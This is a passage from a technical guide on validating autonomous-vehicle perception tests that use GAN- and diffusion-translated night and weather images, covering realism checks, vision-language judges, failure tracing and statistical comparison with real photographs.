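Suppose brightness is the only feature. Real night photographs have a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 5, and the background, which is all the conditions together, has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 30. A translated street with many lit lamps has a brightness of 35, which is 3 standard deviations from night and 1.5 from the background, so its d_rel is 1.5. An almost black image with a brightness of 5 is also 3 standard deviations from night, but 2.5 from the background, so its d_rel is only 0.5.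 The black image gets the better score although it may show nothing.

The method needs many real photographs. Ruck and colleagues had roughly 790 per condition for fitting, but one of their two feature networks produces 1,024 features. A covariance matrix computed from fewer images than features has no inverse, so the tester must apply a correction or reduce the number of features, and that choice affects the distances.

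### Asking vision-language models

Ruck and colleagues compared four image editors with two filter libraries, imgaug and albumentations. They combined this distance with verdicts from three vision-language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received the source and altered images side by side, and a yes verdict required the altered image to look realistic and preserve the scene. With 40 images, four conditions and three models judging them, each method received about 480 verdicts.

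The table shows the share of yes verdicts and the mean d_rel, which is computed from the features of CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. For real photographs, the columns for all conditions show the average of the four conditions.

| Images | Accepted, all conditions | Distance, all conditions | Accepted, night | Distance, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.948 | 53.7 | 0.958 | 185.0 |
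| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.902 | 57.8 | 0.958 | 135.0 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 0.858 | 46.5 | 0.840 | 130.3 |
| Flux Kontext | 0.626 | 99.9 | 0.176 | 219.8 |
| imgaug | 0.263 | 201.5 | 0.158 | – |
| albumentations | 0.242 | 299.6 | 0.125 | – |
| Real photographs | 0.96 | 1.8 | 1.000 | 2.0 |

Every editor did better than both filter libraries on both measures. The filters did reasonably well only on fog, where acceptance was 0.617 for imgaug and 0.642 for albumentations.

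For snow, Qwen and Flux scored 0.925 and real photographs scored 0.917, but this doesn't show that the edited snow is better than real snow. The judges saw each real photograph alone and decided only whether it showed the condition, while an edited image also had to preserve its source. Ruck and colleagues also relied on ACDC's labels without checking each real photograph.

The judges applied different standards. GPT-4o accepted 72% of the altered images, Claude 76% and Gemini 44%. Cohen's κ measures their agreement beyond chance as

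κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e the share expected by chance. It was 0.69 for Claude and GPT-4o, 0.45 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.37 for Claude and Gemini. On real photographs it was only 0.13 to 0.33, but this is less alarming than it seems. When two judges accept nearly everything, they agree often by chance alone. Claude and GPT-4o had a κ of 0.19 on real photographs, although their acceptance rates imply that they agreed on about 91% of them.

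Gemini accepted 99% of the real photographs, so it may have detected flaws in the altered ones that the other judges missed. But the instructions told each judge which images were augmentations, and Gemini may just have judged those more strictly. The four editors ranked in the same order with Gemini alone, with the other two judges, and with all three. However, the acceptance rate for Qwen's images was 85% with Gemini alone and almost 100% with the other two judges, so a tester who requires "90% acceptance" has to name the judges.

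The two measures disagreed most on night images. Some of Flux's were so dark that all three judges rejected them, yet their distances, 92 to 142, were lower than the 337 to 406 of night images by Gemini and Qwen that all three judges accepted. Ruck and colleagues inspected these images themselves and agreed with the judges, because a black picture is useless for most tests. For the van's headlights-only severity, the preference for visible scenes could be a disadvantage. Real unlit roads are very dark, and judges may reject the most faithful images because they lack street lamps.

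Three language models classified the judges' written reasons, which produced the split between filters that looked false and editors that altered the scene. One judge praised the fog in a Qwen image but noted that a black car and a white van had vanished from the road. The pattern for Qwen comes from only 25 rejections. The researchers also did not plant known faults, so the number of missing cars that all three judges overlooked is unknown.

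No human panel checked the study's verdicts, and all the photographs came from one collection. None of the six methods was a GAN, so the acceptance rates don't apply to CycleGAN or related methods. The authors work for Advai, a London company that tests AI systems. They advise using the scores to rank methods rather than to certify images.

Judges of this kind can also respond to irrelevant information. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (2026) added cues unrelated to quality and found 34 significant changes in agreement with people, 33 of them decreases. When the researchers falsely told the models that most people preferred the image humans had rejected, all five judges agreed less with the human verdicts. A tester should keep earlier verdicts and the translator's name out of the prompt.

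### A checking procedure for the van

The following limits are examples for the imaginary van. Its tester sets them using translated images that will not be in the test, before running the detector on any test image.

| Check | Limit | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Road and vehicle masks | Reject if either class scores below 0.9 | Small objects and anything without a mask |
| Each labelled pedestrian | Send to a person if the checking network finds nobody in the box | Pedestrians who remain but look wrong |
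| Distance to the nearest real night photograph | Inspect the 200 most distant images | Missing objects in an otherwise ordinary street |
| FID for each severity | At most 1.5 times the value between two real sets of equal size | Rare faults |
| Three vision-language judges | Send to a person if any judge says no | Faults that all three overlook |
| Human audit | 300 accepted and 300 rejected images, chosen at random | Faults in fewer than about 1% of accepted images |

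The tester can measure how well the pedestrian check works by painting 100 pedestrians out of good translated images and counting how many of the removals the check detects. Auditors then inspect accepted images to estimate how many real faults remain. If they find none in 300 images, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted images are faulty, because a 1% fault rate would produce 300 clean images only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.05).

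The auditors compare each night image with its source to tell erased pedestrians from hidden ones. If the pavement is visible where a pedestrian stood, the translator erased the pedestrian and the image is invalid. If that spot is too dark to see, the image may be faithful, so the auditors keep it and the five viewers from the van's label rule decide how to label the pedestrian.

The tester logs every rejection with the source image, severity, translator version, random seed, scores and reason. The log should also count the attempts for each street. Generating a new image after each rejection, as Baresi and colleagues did, keeps every street in the test. But if the check is prone to rejecting dark images, repeated attempts will tend to select the brightest version of each dark street.

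### When hard scenes fail more often

Rejections can bias the result even if every accepted image is perfect. Suppose 5,000 faithful night images each show one pedestrian, 3,500 on bright streets and 1,500 on dark ones. The detector finds 90% of the pedestrians on bright streets and 60% on dark ones, so its overall recall is 81%. The check wrongly rejects 4% of the bright images and half of the dark ones, mostly those with the faintest pedestrians. The detector finds 80% of the pedestrians in the dark images that pass but would have found only 40% in those that fail. Its recall on the remaining 4,110 images is 88%, seven points too high.

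The tester can detect part of the problem by using the log to compare the rejection rates for bright and dark streets. The tester could then double the weight of the remaining dark images to make up for the rejected half. This lowers the estimate only to 87%, because the remaining images are easier than the rejected ones.

The audited sample of rejected images allows a better correction. The auditors pick out the faithful images in the sample, and the tester runs the detector on these as well. Weighting each one to represent the similar rejected images outside the sample brings the recall estimate back to about 81%. With only 300 audited rejections, the correction is rough, so the tester should report recall with and without it.

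## Running the test and finding the cause of a failure

Once the images have passed the checks, the tester runs the model on each source image and its translated version and counts the failures. The count doesn't show why the model failed. A detector may miss a pedestrian because the street is dark, because the translator distorted the pedestrian, or because the original detection was so uncertain that almost any change to the image would have caused a miss.

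### Steering networks in translated snow and rain

In 2018, Zhang and colleagues ran DeepRoad, the first test of this kind to use a GAN. They trained UNIT to turn sunny highway frames into heavy snow and hard rain, using 1,000 YouTube frames of each. All the snow came from a single 29-minute recording of a morning drive in Greenville, North Carolina. All the rain came from a 69-minute video of one rainstorm, titled "Rain on a car roof 1 hour asmr", after they removed the frames that showed moving wipers.

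They translated two highway clips from the Udacity driving challenge, 20,826 frames in all, and ran three steering networks on both versions. With a tolerance of 10 degrees, the translated snow produced 11,635 violations for Autumn, 4,839 for Chauffeur and 334 for Rwightman. The table shows these counts as shares of all frames.

| Network | Snow, 10° | Snow, 40° | Rain, 10° | Rain, 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
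| Autumn | 55.9% | 49.2% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| Chauffeur | 23.2% | 3.1% | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Rwightman | 1.6% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0% |

Snow caused almost seven times as many violations as rain for Chauffeur but only half as many for Rwightman, so neither condition was harder for every network. Rwightman was the steadiest of the three overall, although it had ranked below the other two in the challenge. A low violation count doesn't show that a network steers well, because a network that always steered straight ahead would have none.

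The violation counts don't fully support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that Autumn or Chauffeur might drive well on a fine day but hit the kerb or an oncoming car in rain or snow. No car moved during the test. Neighbouring frames of a video also show nearly the same road, so one bad stretch can produce hundreds of violations.

### The count that stays at 5,279

Autumn oddly had the same number of violations in rain, 5,279, at tolerances of 10, 20, 30 and 40 degrees. Chauffeur's count fell from 710 to 71 over the same range, as expected if most errors were small and some were large. Autumn's steering angle therefore changed either by no more than 10 degrees or by more than 40. The correct steering angle on a highway is usually close to zero, so a change of more than 40 degrees probably put many of Autumn's outputs beyond the 25 degrees that the car can steer.

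Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn did badly because it doesn't use earlier frames, whereas Chauffeur bases each steering angle on the previous 100. But a program first converts the photographs into optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the picture has moved since the last frame, and Autumn steers from that. UNIT translates every frame separately, which tends to cause flicker. If the generated rain and reflections jump about between frames, the optical flow contains motion that never happened on the road.

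This explanation is an inference that the DeepRoad experiment did not test. An output stuck at an extreme value or a mistake in the counting program could also produce a constant count. A tester could first compare the optical flow of the sunny clip with that of its rainy version, since the camera moved identically in both. The tester could also translate one frame into rain and make the next by shifting the rainy frame's pixels according to the motion in the sunny clip. If Autumn steered normally on that pair, the flicker caused the violations, and they would be weak evidence of how Autumn handles rain.

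### Searching for the worst night

UNIT gives each street one version of a condition. Li, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Testing DNN-based Autonomous Driving Systems under Critical Environmental Conditions*, searched for the most damaging version instead. Their tool, TACTIC, starts from a random MUNIT style code, changes it slightly, and keeps the new code if it scores higher. A code scores higher if its images cause large changes in steering and neuron activity that earlier images had not produced. The search ends after 100 changes without an improvement, and took about 15 hours per style. For the steering network Dave-orig at night, with a tolerance of 10 degrees, the styles it found caused an average of 4,885 violations in 5,614 frames (87%), compared with 613 (11%) for DeepRoad. The 34 people surveyed rated the two tools' images about equally realistic. But because larger steering changes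 raise the score, the search will select a style with a disruptive flaw as readily as one that resembles a difficult night. The 87% is also a worst case, so a tester shouldn't report it as the failure rate on ordinary nights.

### Letting the network drive

In closed-loop testing, the network steers a simulated car, so each output affects the next image. *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that many safety violations in closed-loop tests did not appear as large errors on single images, because small errors accumulate as the car drifts. All the large single-image errors led to severe violations. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) likewise warns that a network's average error on recorded images poorly predicts how well it drives.

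Baresi and colleagues put their distilled CycleGANs into the Udacity simulator and had four lane-keeping networks drive in it. They ran 108 simulations of 2,000 steps each, one for each combination of nine conditions, three editing methods and four networks. The cars left their lane 519 times and collided with something 81 times, for a total of 600 failures. The same networks failed 31 times under the simulator's own lighting and weather settings, but it has only a few of these.

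The researchers grouped the nine conditions by how much the edited images differed from the networks' training images. They measured this difference by training a separate network to compress and rebuild the training images, then checking how badly it rebuilt the edited ones. The table shows the total failure count for each group.

| Editing method | Sunny, summer, afternoon | Autumn, desert, winter | Dust storm, forest, night | Total |
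|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | 35 | 124 | 252 | 411 |
| Inpainting | 12 | 24 | 61 | 97 |
| Inpainting with a second pass | 22 | 20 | 50 | 92 |

Images made from written instructions caused over two thirds of the failures, even though people had rated them the least realistic of the three kinds. Baresi and colleagues offer two explanations, and their data partly support each.

The networks may have failed because the images were unrealistic, even though the images had passed the road-shape check (OC-TSS). A sunny afternoon is not a difficult condition, so the 35 failures in the first group were probably caused more by the redrawing than by the weather. The extra failures with written instructions also came almost entirely from the three convolutional networks, which analyse an image through small patches. Together, these networks failed 362 times with written instructions and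 46 times with inpainting and a second pass. The fourth network, a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other, failed 49 times with written instructions and 46 times with the other method. If the instruction-edited conditions had been harder to drive in, the transformer would probably have failed more often in them too.

Alternatively, written instructions may have changed the scene more, and the other images may have been too easy. Plain inpainting leaves a lane-keeping network its familiar daylit road to follow, even under a night sky. The rebuilding error reached 0.218 for instruction-edited images in the least familiar conditions, but only 0.078 for plain inpainting and 0.082 for inpainting with a second pass. The failure counts were similar where the errors were similar. Instruction editing caused 35 failures at an error of 0.074, while inpainting with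 a second pass caused 50 at 0.082.

The rebuilding error can't be used to tell whether a failure comes from the network or from a badly translated image, because a distorted road raises the error just as real darkness would. The study also didn't include driving on real roads in these conditions. The 600 failures are therefore possible faults to investigate, and an unknown share of them are actual faults of the networks.

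In the CARLA simulator, Baresi and colleagues tested InterFuser, which uses three cameras and a laser scanner, in ten city scenarios. It committed no infractions on the unedited images. On the edited ones, it ran 25 red lights and hit three vehicles, and the share of the route it completed fell from 84% to 78%. The edited runs covered several conditions, so they also gave InterFuser more chances to fail. The image check compared the outlines of the traffic lights before and after editing, so it could miss a red lamp that the editing had turned orange or washed out. Someone would have to look at those 25 lights before blaming InterFuser. The laser data came straight from the simulator and stayed as clean as on a clear day, which may have hidden other failures.

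### Moving a railway scene gradually into night

In *Towards Scenario-based Safety Validation for Autonomous Trains with Deep Generative Models*, Decker, Bhattarai and Lebacher (2023) looked more closely at individual failures. They tested PSPNet, a segmenter, on 1,360 held-out images from RailSem19, a public collection of 8,500 views from the front of trains and trams, labelled with 19 classes. Pix2pixHD redrew each test image from its label map and one style vector for each labelled region. For night, they replaced the style of the sky with that of a typical night sky and regenerated the whole image. For snow, they replaced the styles of all the classes.

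The table gives the IoU for five classes.

| Class | Original photographs | Redrawn as sunny | Redrawn as night |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Cars | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Trucks | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Vehicles on the rails | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.17 |
| Rail track | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

A large part of the model's apparent weakness at night, including in detecting vehicles on the line, probably comes from the generator. The score for people was 0.30 lower on the night images (last column) than on the originals (first column), but redrawing the scenes in sunshine (middle column) already lowered it by 0.14. For trucks, the score fell by 0.23 in sunshine and 0.30 at night. Decker and colleagues noticed that pix2pixHD drew sky, plants, ground and rails well but often distorted buildings, people and cars. The score for rail track, which it drew well, barely fell. The sunny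 images are only a rough control, because some of the original photographs show cloud or darkness. Redrawing each image in its own style would have isolated the generator's effect better.

They also moved single images towards night in small steps by blending the original style with the night style. In one sequence, PSPNet accurately marked a vehicle on the track ahead at first, then lost it as the scene darkened. By then the vehicle itself had become unnatural, so PSPNet might not make the same mistake on a real night. In another sequence, PSPNet confused rail track with tram track in the sunny version, then suddenly got it right on the way to night, although the rails had hardly changed. On the way to snow, it switched from right to wrong, although the tracks looked nearly the same in every picture.

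Darkness can't explain an error that disappears as the image gets darker. The model was close to the boundary between two answers, and any small change could switch its answer. A gradual sequence of images helps because the tester can find the step where the output changes and compare the images on either side of it. If the output flips back and forth, the model is unstable there. If it changes once, at the step where the object loses its shape, the translator is the more likely cause. If the object keeps its shape and gradually gets harder to see, the darkness is probably the cause.

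### Tracing one failure

If the van's detector finds a pedestrian in a daytime photograph but misses the same pedestrian in the headlights-only version, the tester can narrow down the cause in five steps.

The tester uses the night-to-day generator to turn the night image back into day, then runs the detector on the result. If the detector still misses the pedestrian, one of the two translations has damaged the scene, and the night image is suspect. Finding the pedestrian again proves little, because the night image may contain a hidden copy of the day image. Chu and colleagues showed that faint noise destroys such a copy, so the tester can add a little noise to the night image before translating it back. If the detector finds the pedestrian only when no noise is added, the pedestrian was probably stored in the hidden copy and may not be visible in the night image.

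**Translating day to day** serves as a control because it puts the photograph through the same kind of processing without changing the condition. *ImageNet-E* (2023) used a similar control on photographs of animals. Its diffusion model added noise to each photograph and removed it again without deliberately changing anything. This lowered the accuracy of the classifier ResNet50 by 2.0 points, whereas giving the animals busier backgrounds lowered it by 13.4, so the editing process accounted for only a small part of the drop. With MUNIT, the tester can combine the photograph's content with another daytime style. With CycleGAN, the obvious control is to give the night-to-day generator a daytime photograph. But if the identity loss has taught the generator to leave daytime photographs unchanged, the control will alter the photograph less than the real translation does and will miss some of the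 damage.

A control can also show that the target condition hardly matters. In *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025) used violations as crash warnings on recordings from the Udacity simulator. When Stable Diffusion edited the images into snow, the violations predicted 141 of 196 crashes and raised 72 false alarms. When it only altered the background slightly, they predicted 137 and raised 77 false alarms. Snow made almost no difference to the warnings, so most of the violations probably marked places where the network was already unsteady.

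**A second translator can help show whether the darkness or the translation caused the failure.** It should work differently from the first, since two CycleGANs trained on the same photographs are likely to share their faults. In Baresi and colleagues' simulations, the steering network DAVE-2 failed 107 times with one editing method and four times with another, so a result from a single translator may depend mostly on the choice of translator. If the detector also misses the pedestrian in an image from AutoWeather4D, which calculates the lamplight, darkness becomes a more likely cause. Both images could still be wrong in the same way, for example if neither contains enough camera noise.

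The tester can check whether the same failure occurs in real photographs. The van has no real night photograph of this pedestrian at this spot, but it may have some of similar pedestrians. The tester describes the failure in searchable terms, such as "dark coat, under 80 pixels tall, more than ten metres from a lamp", and collects every real night image that fits. If the detector misses most of those people too, the translated image has revealed a real weakness. Even a few dozen examples help. Zhang and colleagues had 1,000 real snow frames for DeepRoad, but their steering counts come only from translated frames.

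**A person compares the source, the night image and the controls** side by side and records whether the pedestrian has changed shape, moved or vanished. For *DeepTest*, all the authors reviewed the suspected false alarms and had to agree on them, though they called the process subjective. People also notice changes that nobody thought to check for. When Liang and colleagues showed people driving scenes to which an editor had added pedestrians, some viewers objected to missing trees, which the editor had removed to make room.

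The first three steps need no human labour, so the tester can run them on every failure and inspect only those that remain unexplained.

### Counting scenes in pairs

A difference between two failure totals may be due to chance, even though a single failure can have an obvious cause. Suppose the van's tester picks one photograph from each of 400 places and counts a scene as failed if the detector misses at least one pedestrian the viewers could see.

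| | Passes at night | Fails at night |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes by day** | 310 | 48 |
| **Fails by day** | 22 | 20 |

The detector fails on 42 scenes by day (10.5%) and 68 at night (17%). The 330 scenes with the same result both times contain no evidence about which condition is harder. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 70. If translation made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fail by day or at night, like the toss of a coin, and the split would be close to 35 and 35. Writing b for the scenes that fail only at night and c for those that fail only by day, the test statistic is

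(b − c)² / (b + c) = (48 − 22)² / 70 = 9.7.

Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 5% of the time, and one of 9.7 or more about 0.2% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in the failure rate runs from about 2.5 to 10.5 percentage points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The test establishes a difference between source and translated images, but not that darkness caused it. To check for an effect of darkness, the tester runs the same 400 scenes through the day-to-day control and compares the results with those for the night images. Suppose the detector fails on 58 control scenes, with 34 scenes failing only at night and 24 only in the control. The statistic is (34 − 24)² / (34 + 24) = 1.7, and a value at least that large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. Of the 26 additional failures at night, 16 had already appeared when the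 translator redrew the scene in daylight. The other ten could be due to chance or to a real effect of night. The confidence interval for that effect runs from about 1 point below zero to 6 above, so the tester would need more scenes to find out.

When only a few scenes give different results by day and by night, the statistic is unreliable, and the tester should calculate the coin-toss probability directly. If five scenes fail only at night and none fail only by day, the probability of a split this uneven in either direction is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, which is weak evidence.

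The test also assumes that the scenes are independent. If the tester had taken ten neighbouring frames from each place and got the same result on all ten, every count would be ten times larger, and so would the statistic. For the comparison with the control, it would rise from 1.7 to 17 and seem conclusive, even though the tester had added no new places. Applying McNemar's test to DeepRoad's 20,826 frames as if they were independent scenes would overstate the evidence in the same way. The tester can instead use one frame per place or treat each drive as a single unit.

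### When nothing fails

Suppose the detector is tested on 1,000 translated scenes, each with one visible pedestrian, and misses none. As with the audit of 300 accepted images, this result only sets an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, that limit is about 3/n for n scenes, or 0.3% here. That rate may not be safe, because a van that drove past 2,000 such pedestrians in a night could still miss six of them.

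The limit applies to scenes chosen in the same way, redrawn by the same translator and accepted by the same checks. If the 1,000 images came from only 40 drives and failures tend to cluster by drive, the images may be worth little more than 40 independent observations, which would put the limit near 3/40, or 7.5%. The limit doesn't apply to real nights. If the translator leaves every pedestrian faintly lit, the detector could score perfectly on the translated images and still miss a third of the people on an unlit road. Finding no violations of a metamorphic relation would be even weaker evidence, because the relation ignores pedestrians whom the detector misses both by day and at night.

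The test cannot show that a failure rate is very low. Showing that the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent scenes without a failure. The van has only 5,000 source photographs. Translating each into sixty different nights would produce 300,000 images, but they would not be independent because they would repeat the same streets and people.

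## Comparing scores on translated and real images

A developer may want a translated night test to predict a detector's score on real night photographs, how several detectors would rank, and which objects each would miss. A test can predict one of these correctly and get the others wrong. Suppose three detectors score 20, 30 and 40 on real night photographs and 50, 55 and 60 on translated ones. The ranking is the same, so the developer would choose the best detector, but all three would pass a threshold of 45 that none reaches on real photographs. Finding out which predictions are reliable requires running the same models on both kinds of image.

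### A close overall score and three wrong ones

Xu and colleagues made this comparison with images from the CycleGAN they had adapted to their own driving camera. They trained the detector YOLOv5 on 3,511 photographs of Californian highways, all taken in daytime. They then tested it on 149 real night photographs and on 149 daytime photographs that the CycleGAN had translated into night. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of each class's average precision over five training runs.

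| Class | Objects, real night | Score, real night | Objects, translated night | Score, translated night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,055 | 0.189 ± 0.033 | 996 | 0.392 ± 0.052 |
| Large vehicles | 227 | 0.132 ± 0.040 | 180 | 0.051 ± 0.010 |
| Motorbikes | 12 | 0.294 ± 0.058 | 21 | 0.119 ± 0.038 |
| All | 2,294 | 0.205 ± 0.021 | 1,197 | 0.188 ± 0.026 |

The overall scores on translated and real images differ by less than the variation between training runs, but only because the errors for the three classes almost cancel. On translated images, the score was 0.20 too high for cars, 0.08 too low for large vehicles and 0.18 too low for motorbikes.

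Suppose the developer requires a score of at least 0.30 for cars. The detector passes on the translated images with 0.392, although it scores only 0.189 on real night photographs. If the requirement for large vehicles is 0.10, the detector wrongly fails on the translated images, since it would have passed on real ones.

The translated set led to the same broad finding as the real one. Detectors trained with the same daytime photographs scored about 0.64 in daylight, so either night set shows that the detector loses roughly 70% of its score after dark. Large vehicles scored lowest on both sets, but the highest-scoring class was motorbikes on real images and cars on translated ones.

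The two sets show different scenes, and Xu and colleagues attribute the differences between classes to the objects in them. The real night photographs contain about 14 cars each and the translated ones about 7. The number of cars can't by itself explain the lower real score, because the same number of false alarms lowers precision less when there are more cars to find. But busy roads also have more cars that are distant or partly hidden, and these are harder to detect. Alternatively, the CycleGAN may have left too much daylight on the translated cars, making them easier to detect. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

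The motorbike scores support hardly any conclusion because the real set contains only 12 motorbikes, so detecting one more raises recall by about 8 points. The standard deviations don't reflect this uncertainty, since all five detectors were tested on the same 12. Xu and colleagues called their results inconclusive on whether a developer can measure a detector's performance with GAN images alone.

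### Photographing the same scene twice

Let T(A) be the score on translated photographs of a set of scenes A, and R(A) the score on real night photographs of the same scenes. If the real photographs show other scenes, B, the measured difference is

T(A) − R(B) = [T(A) − R(A)] + [R(A) − R(B)].

The first bracket is the error due to translation, which the developer wants to know. The second is the difference between two sets of real scenes and does not depend on the translator. If B is the same as A, the second bracket is zero. Xu and colleagues could measure only the sum of the two brackets.

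Repeated drives along the same route show the same streets with different traffic. This matters less for a segmentation model, since most of the pixels it labels belong to roads, buildings and plants. It matters more for a detector, because the objects it has to find differ between drives even when the camera and location match. The closed-track pairs in DarkDriving largely avoid this problem for cars, because the other vehicles were parked.

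The van's tester can restage daytime scenes with pedestrians at night. The tester picks 200 pedestrians at random from the labelled daytime photographs and returns to each place after dark. A volunteer in similar clothes stands where the pedestrian stood, and the van drives past at its usual speed so that the photograph has the usual blur. This gives 200 pairs, each with a translated image and a real night photograph of nearly the same scene. At 20 places a night, the work takes ten nights.

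### Ranking forty segmenters

Xu and colleagues tested one detector design, so their data can't show whether translated images rank different models correctly. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, Loiseau, Vu and colleagues (2023) compared 40 publicly available segmenters, from small, fast networks to large transformers, all trained only on Cityscapes. They scored each one on real ACDC photographs and on generated images of the same condition.

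Loiseau and colleagues generated most of their images with Stable Diffusion 1.5. They trained a ControlNet on Cityscapes photographs and their label maps, then gave it the label maps of other Cityscapes images, with captions that ended in phrases such as "in snow". The results are therefore new pictures generated from labels rather than altered photographs. For comparison, they used TSIT, an image-to-image GAN trained on real photographs of the target conditions.

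The Pearson correlation r measures agreement between the segmenters' scores on generated and real images. It is 1 if the real scores rise in a straight line with the generated ones and 0 if the two have no linear relation. For TSIT, r was 0.83 at night, 0.84 in rain and 0.81 in snow. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, it was 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85. TSIT, a GAN, had correlations almost as high as the diffusion model's, but it needed photographs of each condition, while the diffusion model needed only a caption.

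A developer could also rank the models by their ordinary scores on clear Cityscapes photographs, without generating any images. This would work badly at night, because the correlation between clear-weather scores and real night scores was below 0.43. In fog, it would work about as well as using Stable Diffusion 1.5, since clear-weather scores had a correlation of 0.78 and scores on the generated images had 0.77. SDXL, a larger version, reached 0.89, and a simulator that calculates fog from distance reached 0.82.

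*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how a clear-weather ranking can mislead. The researchers added measured amounts of fog, darkness and other conditions to 7,481 photographs from KITTI and scored three detectors with F1, which combines precision and recall. On the clear photographs, YOLO11s led with 0.782, followed by Faster R-CNN with 0.734 and RT-DETR-L with 0.699. With fog at half strength and darkness at full strength, the order reversed. RT-DETR-L scored 0.667, Faster R-CNN 0.663 and YOLO11s 0.643, and only YOLO11s fell below the required 0.65. Such reversals depend on the exact conditions, and YOLO11s still met the requirement most often over all 4,201 combinations.

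Loiseau and colleagues found that about 500 generated images were enough for a stable correlation. A sample that size limits only the effect of chance differences between images, and generating more would not correct a mistake that the generator makes in all of them.

Realism scores for a whole set of images poorly predicted whether the set would give the right ranking of models. TSIT's night images had an FID of 254 against ACDC's night photographs, worse than the 237 for ordinary daytime Cityscapes photographs, yet they gave a far more accurate ranking. FID also measures differences in street layout between the two collections, which matter little for ranking.

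Selecting images by hand did help in a related experiment. Loiseau and colleagues painted objects that don't belong on a road, such as armchairs and penguins, into Cityscapes photographs, and measured how well the objects could be detected from each segmenter's confidence scores. On 656 images that people had picked for their realism, the results had a correlation of around 0.8 with results on real photographs of strange objects. The correlation was somewhat lower with all 23,040 images.

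### What a correlation of 0.83 leaves open

A high correlation doesn't mean the scores on translated images are right. For the three detectors that scored 20, 30 and 40 on real images and 50, 55 and 60 on translated ones, r is exactly 1.

Even the order of the segmenters is less certain than a correlation of 0.83 may suggest. The GAN scores account for only 69% (0.83 squared) of the variance in the real night scores. If both sets of scores follow bell-shaped distributions, ranking two randomly chosen segmenters by their GAN scores gives the wrong order about 19% of the time.

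The risk is greater for models of similar quality. Suppose the real scores of the 40 segmenters have a standard deviation of 10 points. A prediction based on the GAN score then has a typical error of 10 × √(1 − 0.69) = 5.6 points. If the predictions for two models are 15 points apart, the model with the higher prediction also does better on real photographs about 97% of the time. If they are 3 points apart, this drops to about 65%. A developer choosing between the last few versions of one detector usually faces a gap closer to 3 points. These figures fit Loiseau and colleagues' recommendation to use generated images as a first step that filters out weak prototypes.

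With 40 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.83 runs from 0.70 to 0.91, so the study gives no reason to prefer a generator with a correlation of 0.85 to one with 0.83. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because many of the 40 models are different sizes of the same design.

Models are harder to rank on a single class than on the mean over all classes. With Stable Diffusion 1.5 at night, the correlation was 0.72 for people, 0.71 for cars, 0.39 for motorbikes and 0.32 for buses. Loiseau and colleagues link the low figure for buses to how rarely they appear in the night photographs. The van's developer cares most about pedestrians and should expect a correlation closer to 0.72 than to 0.85, which would leave about half of the variance unexplained.

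### When a simple filter is enough

Agnihotri and colleagues ran a similar comparison with the hand-written filters of Common Corruptions, set to the middle of their five strengths. The table lists their correlations for the matching filters beside those of Loiseau and colleagues. The two studies used different sets of segmenters, so small differences between the last column and the others are not meaningful.

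| Real condition | TSIT (GAN) | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL | Simple filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.27 (brightness) |
| Rain | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.90 | – |
| Snow | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.87 (snow) |
| Fog | – | 0.77 | 0.89 | 0.35 (fog) |

The brightness filter worked as well as any generator for ranking segmenters in snow. It only makes pictures lighter, so a tester needs a generator for night.

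The frost filter, which lays a picture of frost over the image, predicted real fog better (a correlation of 0.68) than the fog filter did (0.35). A filter evidently doesn't have to resemble a condition to reveal which models cope well with damaged images. The fog filter's correlation also depends on the models tested. Loiseau and colleagues found 0.70 with their 40 segmenters, twice what Agnihotri and colleagues found with theirs. A developer therefore can't assume that a correlation found with one collection of models holds for another.

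Agnihotri and colleagues averaged each model's score over all 15 filters and found a correlation of 0.76 with its score on ACDC. They conclude that filters are a reliable substitute for real conditions when comparing models. However, they don't report how well clear-weather scores correlate with ACDC scores. Part of the 0.76 may reflect that a good segmenter scores well on almost any images.

### Better models or sturdier models

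Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, developed a way to remove this effect. They tested 204 image classifiers in 213 conditions and defined effective robustness as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

Here acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on the ordinary test images, and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the changed ones. The function β predicts a standard model's accuracy on the changed images from its ordinary accuracy. Suppose models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually get 68% on the changed images. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy that gets 71% on the changed images has an effective robustness of 3 points. If its ordinary accuracy were 83% and β predicted 71% at that level, its effective robustness would be zero.

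Taori and colleagues then checked whether models with high effective robustness to artificial changes also had it on natural ones. Their main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating the procedure used for the original test set. The correlation was 0.24 for the average over many filters and −0.05 for adversarial attacks, so unusually high robustness to the artificial changes was a poor predictor of unusually good performance on the new photographs.

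Loiseau and colleagues reply that generators have improved enough to make artificial tests meaningful. Their high correlations support this, but the two studies also differed in what they compared, not just in image quality. Taori and colleagues compared an average over many filters with photographs that showed no particular weather, whereas Loiseau and colleagues compared generated night with real night. Taori and colleagues had left open that a specific artificial change might predict a specific natural one. The snow filter supports that possibility, because it is a crude older method and still predicted scores in real snow.

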